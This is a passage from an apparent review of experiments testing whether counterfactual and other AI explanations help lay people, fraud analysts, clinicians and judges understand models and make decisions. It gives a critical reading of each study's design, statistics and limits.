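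Sparsity is also hard to vary by itself. An experimenter could compare a counterfactual that changes one feature by 0.6 of its range with one that changes three features by 0.2 each, which keeps the total change the same. But the Euclidean distances would differ (0.60 and 0.35), and a single large change may be less plausible than three small ones. A test of diversity, as Liedeker and colleagues define it, has to leave out counterfactuals that change only one feature, because these have no diversity score.

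## Experiments that compare counterfactual explanations with simpler information

How much counterfactual explanations seem to help people depends heavily on the simpler information that researchers compare them with. In a lender's refusal letter, for example, that information could be the decision alone, a plain reason ("we refused your application because you earn £30,000"), or a few past applications with their outcomes.

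A counterfactual explanation combines several kinds of information. It shows a second input with the model's output for it, singles out features that matter, and uses "if only" wording. An experiment that compares it with no explanation measures their combined effect. If the comparison group already sees plenty of inputs and outputs, any advantage has to come from better-chosen examples. If the comparison group sees a causal explanation that names the same feature, the counterfactual differs only in its alternative value and its wording.

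### Against no explanation: the Alien Zoo

The clearest evidence in favour of counterfactuals comes from a game called the Alien Zoo. The player starts with a pack of 20 aliens and feeds them for 12 rounds, each time choosing a diet of up to six leaves from each of five plants. A decision tree, a model made of if-then rules, uses the diet to determine a change of between −10 and +10 in the size of the pack, which cannot fall below two. After every second round, players see their last two diets and how each affected the pack. In the study that introduced the game, Kuhl and colleagues randomly chose about half the players to also see a counterfactual for each diet, which was a changed version that would have produced a better result.

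The researchers ran two experiments with 45 crowd workers each and analysed the results of 39 workers in the first and 43 in the second. In the first, adding leaves of plant 2 (up to five) improved a diet only if the diet also had one or two leaves of plant 4 and at least four of plant 5. In the second, the researchers dropped the condition on plant 5.

In the first experiment, players with counterfactuals built up their packs and were significantly ahead from round 9. Nobody in the control group had a pack above the minimum of two at the end. In the simpler second experiment, some control players made progress, but players with counterfactuals were ahead from round 5. The p-values for the earliest of these rounds don't seem to be corrected for comparing 12 rounds, so the gaps may have become reliable slightly later. The overall difference in growth was highly significant in both experiments.

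Control players had little chance to learn in the first experiment, which limits what the gap between the groups can show. Plant 2 had an effect in only about 9% of the possible diets, so someone choosing at random had roughly a one in three chance of missing all of them in 12 rounds. Two bad choices could also shrink a pack to the minimum of two, where a terrible diet and a mediocre one had the same result. Control players at the minimum learned almost nothing from their results, while players given counterfactuals received better diets to try after every second round. The experiment is good evidence that counterfactuals help people who have little else to learn from. But no group saw examples of successful diets without counterfactuals, so nobody knows how much of the benefit such examples would have provided. The second experiment is a fairer test because plant 2 mattered in about 20%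 of diets, which gave the control group a realistic chance of discovering its effect.

The two groups differed less in their knowledge of the rule than in the size of their packs. In the first experiment, players were asked which of the five plants were relevant. Those with counterfactuals classified an average of 3.0 plants correctly. Control players averaged 1.9, about what they would have scored by selecting no plants. In the second experiment the averages were 3.2 and 3.0, not a significant difference. However, the groups differed greatly on the most important plant, plant 2, which was named by every player with counterfactuals but only 57% of the control group.

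### Against inputs and outputs alone

Sixt and colleagues gave their comparison group much more to learn from. Participants judged, for each of five attributes, whether a network relied on it to tell apart Peeky and Stretchy, two abstract animals from the Two4Two generator.

The researchers analysed answers from 192 of their 240 participants. Each participant saw 50 images in one of three displays. The simplest was a grid of ordinary images in five columns, from those the network labelled Peeky with great certainty to those it labelled Stretchy with great certainty. In the counterfactual display, each row showed one animal changing step by step as the network's prediction moved from one label to the other. The third display highlighted "concepts", regions that matched patterns an algorithm had found in the network's internal activity.

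The counterfactual images came from the network itself. It converts an image $x$ into a list of features $\varphi(x)$ by steps that can run exactly in reverse, and its logit is a weighted sum of those features, with weights $w$. Adding a multiple of the weights to the features and running the network backwards gives a new image:

$$\tilde{x}=\varphi^{-1}\big(\varphi(x)+\alpha w\big)$$

The logit changes by $\alpha\,w^{\top}w$, so the researchers could choose $\alpha$ to move the prediction by any amount they wanted.

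| Share of correct answers | Counterfactuals | Sorted grid | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position (relevant) | 100.0% | 85.9% | 45.8% |
| Colour (relevant) | 82.3% | 59.2% | 32.2% |
| Block shape (relevant) | 90.3% | 93.0% | 32.2% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 79.0% | 95.8% | 18.6% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 71.0% | 70.4% | 32.2% |
| Overall | 84.5% | 80.8% | 32.2% |

Participants did slightly better overall with counterfactuals than with the grid, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.441). The differences were larger for individual features. Counterfactuals helped people recognise that leg position and colour mattered, but misled some of them about the background. All three differences were significant after a correction for multiple tests, although the researchers had not planned these tests in advance.

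The colour bias was hard to spot in the grid because it was only a tendency, and both animals appeared in every colour. Many participants reasoned that if colour mattered, all Peekies would be one colour and all Stretchies another, and most of these participants missed the bias. A row of counterfactuals makes the bias easier to see because the same animal changes colour as the prediction changes.

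The background also changed slightly. Sixt and colleagues trained a second network to measure the attributes. Across a row, leg position typically changed by 0.662, block shape by 0.624, colour by 0.440 and the background by 0.045. In their written answers, 29 participants reported no change in the background and concluded that it was irrelevant. Another 21 noticed the change, and 12 of them took it as a sign that the network used the background. Those 12 account for nearly all of the 13 wrong answers. When several attributes change together, the display does not show which ones affected the prediction. A loan counterfactual that raised an applicant's income by £15,000 and age by one month might mislead people in the same way.

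People who saw concepts did worse than guessing on every attribute. They expected the highlighting to mark the decisive part, such as the legs, but it often covered the whole animal. It also could not separate colour from shape. If Sixt and colleagues had compared counterfactuals only with concepts, they would have reported an advantage of 52 percentage points.

Hase and Bansal also compared explanations with inputs and outputs alone, but they tested the same people before and after showing them explanations. Their 32 participants were undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics. They worked with either a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative or one that predicted from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000. In the forward simulation test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new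 ones. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again. In the counterfactual simulation test, they predicted the model's outputs for altered examples, first without and then with explanations of the originals. The model was wrong on half the examples, so participants could not succeed just by giving the true answer.

One of the five explanation methods, Decision Boundary, produces counterfactuals. It looks for the fewest changes to an input's words or features that lead to a different output, and shows the steps to the altered input. With these explanations, accuracy changed by −0.9 percentage points in forward simulation (95% confidence interval −12.8 to 11.0) and by +2.5 points in counterfactual simulation (−9.1 to 14.1). Both intervals include a useful benefit and real harm. Across all five methods, only two of the 20 published comparisons were significant,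 and chance alone would produce about one.

Participants in Hase and Bansal's study saw the same examples and questions twice, and no group took the tests twice without explanations. Practice may therefore have inflated the gains that Hase and Bansal attribute to the explanations, which makes the lack of clear improvement with Decision Boundary more discouraging.

One film review in the study shows why a counterfactual may not help people predict the model's rating of another version. The model rated a sentence about a "bittersweet" film as positive. The explanation replaced "bittersweet" with "sappy", "form" with "link" and "rich" with "unique", which made the rating negative. Participants then had to predict the rating of a version that replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid". The model rated this version negative too, but the explanation didn't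 show which of its three changes had mattered, or whether "teary" would have the same effect as "sappy".

### Against causal explanations

Warren and colleagues compared counterfactuals with causal explanations and with simple descriptions of the verdict. Their 127 participants learned to predict whether an app called SafeLimit would judge people to be over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used a standard formula with five features: units of alcohol, body weight, length of the drinking period, gender, and whether the stomach was full or empty. Participants first made predictions about 40 people. After each prediction, they saw the app's verdict with a counterfactual, a causal explanation, or a description, depending on their group. For a man over the limit, for example, the counterfactual group read that he would have been under it if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. The causal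 group read that he was over the limit because he drank 4 units, and the description group read only that he was over the limit. Participants then predicted the verdicts on 40 more people without feedback or explanations.

| Statement shown | Correct predictions | Satisfaction score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal explanation | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
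| Description only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

People given counterfactuals predicted significantly better than people given descriptions (p = 0.003), though the gain was about two more correct answers in 40. People given causal explanations scored in between and did not differ significantly from either group. These results combine both sets of predictions, and the researchers found no sign that the effect of the explanations differed between the two sets. Participants could answer "don't know", at least in the first set, so part of the gain might come from a greater willingness to guess.

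The counterfactuals had an advantage in content as well as wording. Someone who learns that 3 units would have been acceptable and 4 were too many knows roughly what the limit is for the person in the example. The causal explanation only repeats a number already on the screen.

Warren and colleagues also found that people predicted more accurately when the question concerned a categorical feature (gender or stomach fullness) than a continuous one (units, weight or duration). Accuracy on the categorical features rose between the first and second sets of predictions, while accuracy on the continuous ones stayed about the same. This happened whichever statement people saw, so the improvement seems to have come from experience with the app rather than from the explanations. The researchers suggest that the number of possible values may matter more than the type of feature. Their cases included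 60 different durations and 36 weights, but only two values each for gender and stomach fullness.

The selection of cases may explain much of this difference. Warren and colleagues used a case for a feature only if changing that feature would reverse the verdict. The formula gives a woman a higher blood alcohol level than an otherwise identical man, so every woman in the gender cases must have been over the limit and every man under it. Likewise, everyone with an empty stomach in the stomach cases must have been over the limit. Each question told participants which feature to consider, so anyone who noticed the pattern could answer from that feature alone. The weight cases had no such shortcut, because whether someone of 75 kg is over the limit depends on the other features. The result is weak evidence that developers should prefer counterfactuals that change categorical features.

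Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, made the counterfactual and causal explanations more similar in content by leaving out the numbers. Participants learned, for example, that a woman would have been over the limit if she had drunk more units, or that she was under it because she drank few. Celar and Byrne expected the wording itself to matter because, on their theory, a counterfactual makes people think of two possibilities from the start, what happened and the alternative, while a causal statement initially brings only one to mind. Thinking about the second possibility gives people more information but takes more mental effort.

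Participants rated how helpful the explanations were for 16 cases, then judged 16 new cases without explanations. Some participants used SafeLimit, and others used ChemSafe, an invented app that decides whether chemicals are safe to handle. ChemSafe used the same underlying cases but replaced units of alcohol with pH units and stomach fullness with a "PNEC rating", so participants had no everyday knowledge to draw on. In two of the four experiments, the researchers reversed all the apps' verdicts and explanations, so that drinking less put people over the limit.

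| Participants | What they judged | App's verdicts | Agreement with SafeLimit | Agreement with ChemSafe | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 177 | What the app would decide | Correct | 66% | 56% | Neither |
| 173 | What they would do themselves | Correct | 63% | 57% | Counterfactual |
| 184 | What the app would decide | Reversed | 42% | 52% | Neither |
| 186 | What they would do themselves | Reversed | 43% | 53% | Neither |

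Counterfactuals had an advantage only in the second experiment, where participants imagined that the cases described themselves and decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical. The advantage works out to about 3.5 percentage points, or half a case out of 16. In cases the app judged safe, people who had read counterfactuals agreed with it about 15 points more often than people who had read causal explanations, but in cases it judged unsafe, they agreed about 8 points less often.

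Celar and Byrne suggest that explanations work best when they mention the bad outcome, which here is being over the limit. Counterfactuals mention it when the driver is safe, and causal explanations mention it when the driver is unsafe. But some of the higher accuracy of people who had read counterfactuals may reflect a greater willingness to risk driving instead of a better ability to tell safe cases from unsafe ones. They were more likely to agree with the app about safe cases and to disagree with it about unsafe ones, and both responses mean being prepared to drive.

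The experiments with reversed verdicts show how much people relied on what they already knew. After seeing 16 examples of SafeLimit getting the verdict wrong, participants predicted only 42% of its reversed verdicts, so 58% of their predictions still matched the correct formula. People who used ChemSafe could learn only from the app, and neither kind of explanation taught them much. Their agreement with the app never rose above 57%, when guessing would give 50%. None of the four experiments included a group without explanations, so the better results with SafeLimit could be entirely due to prior knowledge.

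### Rules and ranges

A counterfactual usually identifies one point on the other side of the model's decision boundary. A rule or a range covers more cases, so people might find it easier to apply to a new one. Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, tested rules with a simulated adviser that recommended a higher or lower insulin dose than usual for people with diabetes. One group read rules that gave the threshold at which the advice would have changed, such as 26 °C, the temperature above which the adviser recommended a higher dose. Another group saw two similar past situations, one on each side of the boundary, and a third saw only the advice. The 45 participants did not have diabetes.

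After studying 18 situations, participants predicted the advice in 30 new ones and named the factor that had decided it. The rules made people significantly better at naming the decisive factor but not at predicting the advice, and the examples helped with neither. Each group had only about 15 people, so the study was likely to detect only very large differences and does not rule out a moderate improvement in prediction. Participants who saw no explanation named the right factor nearly 70% of the time, which suggests the situations were fairly easy to interpret.

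In a second experiment with 45 other people, a third of the advice was wrong, and participants had to choose the correct dose themselves. They followed the advice more often when it came with a rule or examples, but did not make significantly more correct decisions. Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that explanations persuade people even when the advice is wrong. The evidence is stronger for examples (p < 0.001) than for rules (p = 0.049), and the result for rules depends on excluding one participant who rarely followed the advice. Their measure also combines right and wrong advice, so it can't show how much of the increase came from people following wrong advice.

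In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) tested interval counterfactuals, which give a range of values for each feature, in a larger study with 236 crowd workers. Participants estimated Dutch house prices with help from an AI. Each group saw either no explanation, feature importance scores, a single counterfactual, or an interval counterfactual. Both kinds of counterfactual described changes that would lower the AI's estimate by €50,000.

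In the first task, participants saw the AI's estimate for each of 20 houses, along with an explanation unless they were in the control group, and guessed the true price. Only the group with intervals made significantly smaller errors than the control group (p = 0.079 for single counterfactuals and 0.163 for feature importance scores). Röber and colleagues conclude that intervals are superior, but they found no significant differences between the three kinds of explanation. The estimated benefits of intervals and single counterfactuals were similar, at 0.16 and 0.12 on a standardised scale. The study supports giving intervals rather than no explanation, but it doesn't establish that intervals are better than single counterfactuals.

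The smaller errors also probably don't reflect a better understanding of the AI, although the researchers suggest they do. In the second task, participants predicted the AI's estimates for 20 new houses, with feedback and an explanation after each answer, and none of the explanations made a significant difference. In the third, they chose whether to price each house themselves or leave it to the AI. People who had seen intervals chose the AI significantly more often than the control group, but only when they could see all ten features of the house. The simplest account of these results is that intervals made people rely on the AI more. Someone who stays close to a reasonably good estimate will make smaller errors even without knowing how the AI arrived at it. Relying on the AI helped in this study because people generally made larger errors on their own. It could have made their estimates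 worse if the AI had been less accurate, but Röber and colleagues did not vary the AI's accuracy.

### Liking an explanation without performing better

People's opinions of counterfactuals often did not match how much the explanations helped. In the study by Warren and colleagues, people preferred counterfactuals to causal explanations but did not predict significantly better with them. They predicted better with counterfactuals than with bare descriptions, but did not find the counterfactuals significantly more satisfying or trustworthy. The descriptions also scored higher than causal explanations on satisfaction and trust, though not significantly, so the apparent preference for counterfactuals may come partly from a dislike of being told what is already on the screen.

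Warren and colleagues collected ratings at the end, when people may have forgotten individual explanations. Celar and Byrne had participants rate each explanation as they read it, and still found a mismatch between ratings and predictions. In their first experiment, people rated counterfactual explanations as clearly more helpful than causal ones for both apps, but their predictions were no more accurate with counterfactuals.

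People were also poor judges of their own understanding. Van der Waa and colleagues found essentially no correlation between how well people thought they understood the adviser and how well they predicted its advice (r = −0.007), although the rules made people feel they understood it better. Hase and Bansal estimated that a rating of 5 rather than 4 on a seven-point scale was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points for film reviews, and between −2.6 and 5.3 for census records. These ranges allow for a modest relationship, but not one strong enough for ratings to replace a test.

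Ratings were more informative in the Alien Zoo, where players with counterfactuals performed better and also found the feedback more helpful. But control players in the first experiment, none of whom rose above the minimum score, rated their feedback's usefulness to others at 3.6 out of 5, compared with 3.4 among players with counterfactuals. Some researchers still measure only preference. In *From Facts to Foils* (2025), 17 participants ranked counterfactual explanations, causal explanations and no explanation for six scenes in a smart home. These rankings cannot show whether any of the options would help people run a smart home.

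### Why the results differ

The studies differ in several ways at once, including whether people could use the explanations while answering.

| Task | Comparison | Explanation available while answering? | Effect of counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding aliens | Past diets and results | No, shown between rounds | Large gain |
| Finding what a network relies on | Sorted grid of images | Yes | Gains and losses that nearly cancel out |
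| Predicting outputs for altered inputs | Inputs and outputs | Yes | +2.5 points, inconclusive |
| Predicting outputs for new inputs | Inputs and outputs | No | −0.9 points, inconclusive |
| Predicting verdicts on drivers | Bare descriptions | No | +4.6 points |
| Predicting verdicts on drivers | Causal explanations | No | +2.2 points, inconclusive |
| Predicting the AI's house prices | No explanation | No | No significant difference |

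The results differ partly because the studies compared counterfactuals with different things. The largest gain came where the control group had the least to learn from, and counterfactuals had no clear overall advantage over a well-designed grid of examples. The task matters too. In the Alien Zoo, each counterfactual showed an improved version of the diet the player had just chosen, which the player could remember and copy in the next round. In most of the other studies, participants had to learn a general lesson from explanations of some cases and apply it to different ones.

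Kuhl and colleagues emphasise that their game was interactive, unlike an earlier experiment by Lim and others in which people read one explanation after another before a separate test and gained nothing from "what if" explanations. None of these studies compared an interactive and a passive version of the same task, though people do tend to learn more from acting than from reading. The house price study also counts against interactivity as a full explanation. Its participants made a prediction, saw the right answer and read an explanation 20 times, yet the explanations did not significantly improve their predictions of the AI.

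The researchers' choice of outcome may explain more. Counterfactuals and similar rules were better at teaching people which features matter than at teaching them to predict outputs. They helped people identify plant 2, the colour bias and the decisive factor in insulin advice, but their effects on predictions ranged from small to undetectable. Predicting outputs requires more information than identifying an important feature. An applicant who learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan knows that income matters and that this amount would have been enough. To predict the decision on someone with fewer debts and an income of £40,000, the applicant would also need to know how the model weighs income against debts, which a single counterfactual that changes only income does not show.

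## Studies with practitioners doing real work

Most participants in the experiments so far were lay people doing simplified tasks that researchers had invented. A fraud analyst or a doctor already knows the subject and is trying to make a good decision rather than predict what a model will do. Results from lay people may therefore not carry over to professionals doing their own jobs.

### Predicting the AI's answer or giving one's own

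The task matters even when the participants are similar. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, ran two online experiments with crowd workers. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on each plate. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answers (forward simulation). In the other, 102 people answered the question themselves, 65 of them with the help of the AI's answer and an explanation.

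Each person who received explanations saw two kinds. One showed four similar plates, and the other listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised. People who predicted the AI's answers were right 64% of the time with either kind, and 62% of them preferred the AI that showed similar plates. When the AI was wrong, people who gave their own answers were right 63% of the time with similar plates and 48% with ingredients, a difference that the prediction task did not show. Even so, 63% of this group preferred the AI that listed ingredients. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

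The researchers think the reason is attention. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but people deciding about a meal can simply accept that answer. Participants in the prediction task found the ingredient lists more demanding than the similar plates. In the decision task, people may have trusted the AI instead of checking the lists.

The researchers did not measure attention directly. In a small follow-up, 11 people gave their own answers while thinking aloud, which probably made them consider the explanations more carefully. Eight of them preferred the similar plates, as people had in the prediction task, but an eight-to-three split could easily be chance. The online experiments also differed in that people who predicted the AI's answers already knew the true fat content and did not have to judge whether the AI was right. Even if attention is not the cause, the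 results are a good reason not to substitute prediction tasks for decision tasks.

### Fraud analysts with and without explanations

Researchers have come closest to application-grounded evaluation in fraud detection. An online retailer's model gives each transaction a fraud score. The system approves low-scoring transactions, declines high-scoring ones, and sends most of the uncertain ones to human analysts. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations of the score helped three professional analysts who already used the system.

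The analysts reviewed 1,300 past transactions, half of them fraudulent. They first saw only the transaction data, then the data with the fraud score, and finally the data and score with an explanation. The explanations came from three attribution methods: LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter. Each explanation listed the six features that most influenced the score, in red if they raised it and in green if they lowered it.

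| Information shown | Transactions | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate sales blocked | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

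The score made analysts faster but less accurate (p = 0.08, significant at the study's 10% threshold). Accuracy was higher with each kind of explanation than with the score alone, but not significantly, and it stayed below the level analysts reached with only the data.

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with the same three analysts and made it more like the analysts' normal work. They used the real fraud rate among reviewed transactions, 15%, and let analysts escalate a suspicious transaction to a senior colleague. They also increased the number of transactions to 500 per condition and added two kinds of fake explanation, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp.

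Their main outcome was money instead of accuracy. Percent dollar regret (PDR) is the share of possible revenue that the retailer loses through analysts' mistakes. With the researchers' estimates filled in and $v_i$ for the value of a transaction, it is

$$\text{PDR}=\frac{\sum_{\text{blocked sales}}0.8\,v_i\;+\sum_{\text{missed frauds}}3\,v_i}{\sum_{\text{legitimate sales}}4\,v_i}$$

A legitimate sale counts as four times its value because the customer is likely to come back. Blocking it costs only 0.8 times its value, since the customer may pay with another card and will probably return. Missing a fraudulent transaction costs three times its value, nearly four times as much as blocking a legitimate sale of the same size.

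| Information shown | PDR | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Escalated | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 51.3 |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 65.6 |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 57.7 |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 |
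| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 62.2 |

This time the score made analysts faster and more accurate. None of the explanations significantly changed PDR or accuracy compared with the score alone, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter significantly slowed the analysts down. Genuine explanations did no better than fake ones. Analysts still felt more confident when they had explanations. They were sure of 36% of their decisions with LIME, which had the worst PDR, and of 24% with the score alone.

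### Which design changes mattered

Amarasinghe and colleagues describe their conclusions as drastically different from those of Jesus and colleagues, partly because they credit the earlier study with finding that explanations significantly improved accuracy, when it had reported that the improvement was not significant. Neither study found clear evidence that explanations make analysts more accurate than the score alone does. Their results differ on the effect of the score itself, which lowered accuracy by 11 points in the 2021 experiment and raised it by almost six in the 2022 one.

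The fraud rate explains part of the difference. If only 15% of the transactions in the 2021 experiment had been fraudulent and the analysts had made errors at the same rates, their accuracy would have been about 77% with data only, 72% with the score, and between 78% and 81% with explanations. The finding that analysts are most accurate with the data alone therefore depended on the artificial fraud rate. But the score would still have lowered accuracy, so something else must explain the rest of the difference. It could be chance, the analysts' greater experience by 2022, or a change in how they worked when fraud was rarer.

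Measuring money instead of accuracy changed the conclusion about the score but not the one about explanations. The score's effect on PDR was small and not significant, because it mostly led analysts to block fewer legitimate sales, and blocking a legitimate sale costs less than approving a fraudulent one. Accuracy is a particularly poor measure here. Someone who approved every transaction would be 85% accurate, better than the analysts in any condition, but would have a PDR of about 13% if all transactions were worth the same.

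Fewer escalations account for about 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved, because the times include a ten-minute penalty for each escalated transaction. The fake explanations were probably the most useful addition. They could show whether any benefit from SHAP came from the content of its explanations or from analysts looking harder at any transaction that came with an explanation.

Each condition had 500 transactions, but only about 75 of them were fraudulent, which left a lot of uncertainty about missed frauds, the most expensive mistakes. Analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score alone and 38% with SHAP. A rough 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from 27 percentage points worse with SHAP to 5 points better. The experiment gives no sign that explanations help, and it doesn't rule out considerable harm.

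### Three analysts and no answer key

Only three analysts were available for this system, so the researchers randomly assigned transactions, rather than analysts, to conditions. The results therefore support conclusions about these three analysts but few about others. All three also went through the main stages in the same order, so the effect of explanations is mixed with the effect of practice. Practice tends to make people faster, so it can't explain why the analysts slowed down when explanations appeared. In interviews, however, one analyst described the experiment as much less stressful than reviewing real transactions, and at least some of the analysts had apparently checked the explanations against the data more carefully than they would on a normal day.

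The retailer knew which transactions were fraudulent, but nobody had an independent record of what drove the model's scores. The explanations may therefore have failed because they misdescribed the model, or because even an accurate description didn't help the analysts. In the 2021 experiment, LIME and TreeInterpreter had only 23.5% of their listed features in common, so a faithfulness benchmark might well rank one far above the other. The analysts' accuracy did not differ significantly between the two methods. Neither team compared the analysts' results with benchmark scores, and with only three methods such a comparison would have shown very little.

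The results also depend on conditions at one workplace. The cost of each mistake came from this retailer's records and its analysts' estimates, and analysts said their priorities vary with the client and the time of year. The experiments mostly covered transactions the model was uncertain about. Explanations might be more useful when a model's prediction rests on stronger evidence.

Experiments with doctors have had mixed results. According to the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap, but the gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. By contrast, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that explanations raised the accuracy of 76 dermatologists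 from 79.9% with the AI's prediction alone to 82.7% (p = 0.013), although 20 of them did worse. The benefit may also depend on experience, since *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites research by Gaube and others in which less experienced clinicians benefited most and experts did not benefit significantly.

Many clinical studies are too small to detect effects of this size. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), eight clinicians' accuracy rose by 10% with an AI system that included explanations, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.619). With so few participants, even a large benefit would have been hard to distinguish from chance.

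### Explaining the score or helping with the task

Some of the same researchers then tested giving people information about the task instead of the model. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching*, were interested in conference organisers who match submitted papers to suitable reviewers, but their 271 participants were crowd workers who read a short summary and chose which of three news articles it described. Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, acknowledge that both the task and the participants were proxies.

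All participants saw a model's score for how well each article matched the summary. Some also saw highlighting in the articles. SHAP highlighted the words that had raised or lowered the score, while a summarisation tool called BERTSum highlighted three key sentences. The researchers also designed a method, Semantic, that highlighted the sentences closest in meaning to each sentence of the summary.

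| Highlighting | Accuracy on hard questions |
|---|---|
| None | 46.6% |
| SHAP | 35.2% |
| BERTSum | 36.7% |
| Semantic | 58.6% |

All three differences from the group without highlighting were significant. Semantic also cut the average time on hard questions from 41.7 to 32.9 seconds. Most participants in every group found the highlighting helpful, including those it had made less accurate.

SHAP was unlikely to help on these questions because the model's top-scoring article was correct only a third of the time, no better than a random choice among three. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of such a score would direct people to misleading evidence. The task also suited Semantic unusually well. The researchers had edited summaries so that a detail from the correct article set it apart from the others, and a method that matches sentences is likely to find that detail. Presentation may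 also have affected the results, since participants who saw SHAP complained most about too much highlighting. The experiment shows that an explanation of a model can be worse than none and that a tool built for the task can beat it, but organisers choosing reviewers might not see the same benefit.

### Professionals who saw counterfactual explanations

According to *Imaginative Thought*, several hundred algorithms generate counterfactual explanations. Few studies have tested these explanations on professionals, and fewer have measured whether the professionals made better decisions. *Understanding the effect of counterfactual explanations on trust* (Lee and Chew, 2023) measured this with seven therapists and ten lay people, who rated how well stroke patients moved in videos. Participants first rated each video on their own, then saw an AI's rating and could change theirs. In one condition,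 the AI's rating came with a chart of its three most important features. The other condition added counterfactuals, which described how the movement would have to differ for the AI to change its rating.

The researchers selected eight videos for each condition so that the AI was wrong about five of them. With counterfactuals, therapists accepted the AI's wrong ratings 11 fewer times and made five more correct decisions out of 56. Lay people accepted 28 fewer wrong ratings and made 24 more correct decisions out of 80.

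The therapists' improvement depended on how often the AI was wrong. With counterfactuals, they accepted 11 fewer of 35 wrong ratings (31%), but also six fewer of 21 right ones (29%). Counterfactuals seem to have made them more sceptical of the AI without helping them tell right ratings from wrong ones. At these rates, counterfactuals would have made therapists' decisions worse if the AI had been right much more than half the time, as it probably would be in a clinic. Lay people were better at telling right ratings from wrong ones, and by the same calculation they would benefit until the AI was right about 80% of the time. These numbers are small, and no group saw the AI's rating without an explanation.

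Therapists took 70 seconds per decision with counterfactuals and 49 without. Participants overall trusted the AI less with counterfactuals (45 out of 100, compared with 74). The AI was wrong so often that lower trust was appropriate, but a developer who judged explanations by trust ratings would have rejected the counterfactuals.

In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) interviewed eight sitting American judges who regularly used the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. The judges decided invented cases while thinking aloud, then saw changes to the defendant's record that would have altered the tool's recommendation, such as one more missed court date. None of the judges changed their decisions.

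All eight judges at first mistook the changes in the counterfactual explanations for facts about the defendant. Once they understood that the changes were hypothetical, they ignored them, because their job was to judge the defendant in front of them. The researchers gave the last four judges more training, and nearly all of those four could explain what a counterfactual was, but they used the information no differently. One judge did say that a large jump in the recommendation after a single small change would raise doubts about the tool, which is how the researchers had hoped judges would use the explanations.

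Yacoby and colleagues point out that judges are used to asking whether an injury would have happened if the defendant had acted differently. The tool's counterfactuals instead describe a defendant with a different past. The study did not measure whether the judges' decisions were right, and thinking aloud may have changed how much attention they paid. But their initial misreading could be serious in a real court, where a judge might detain someone because of a conviction that doesn't exist.

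Researchers sometimes claim clinical value based on computed scores alone. *FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) reports that all its counterfactuals were valid, presents this as a foundation for appropriate trust among clinicians, and says each one represents a "genuinely achievable diagnostic transition". But validity establishes only that the altered input changes the model's diagnosis, not that a patient's condition could change in that way or that a clinician would make better decisions after reading the counterfactual.

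### Applicants acting on the advice

Counterfactual explanations are most often said to help loan applicants, but no published study appears to have followed real applicants to see whether they acted on the advice and were then approved. *GAM Coach* (2023), an interactive tool that suggests ways to get a loan approved, was evaluated with 41 crowd workers. They liked exploring alternatives, but according to *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse* (2024), the tool's suggestions sometimes confused them. Such advice isn't confined entirely to the research literature, since *Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) names Apple's credit card as a working example. Its own analysis is a mathematical model of a lender's incentives, in which advice can leave applicants worse off because the lender may demand more of them.

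A study of real applicants would test assumptions that loan scenarios don't. As *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) notes, researchers distinguish between telling people where they need to get to and telling them how to get there. An applicant who learns that an income of £45,000 would have been enough might take a better-paid job, reapply, and be refused because they had only just started it. The applicant might also assume that any income above £45,000 will do. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) shows that such natural inferences can be false for complex models, so someone who reached £47,000 could still be refused.

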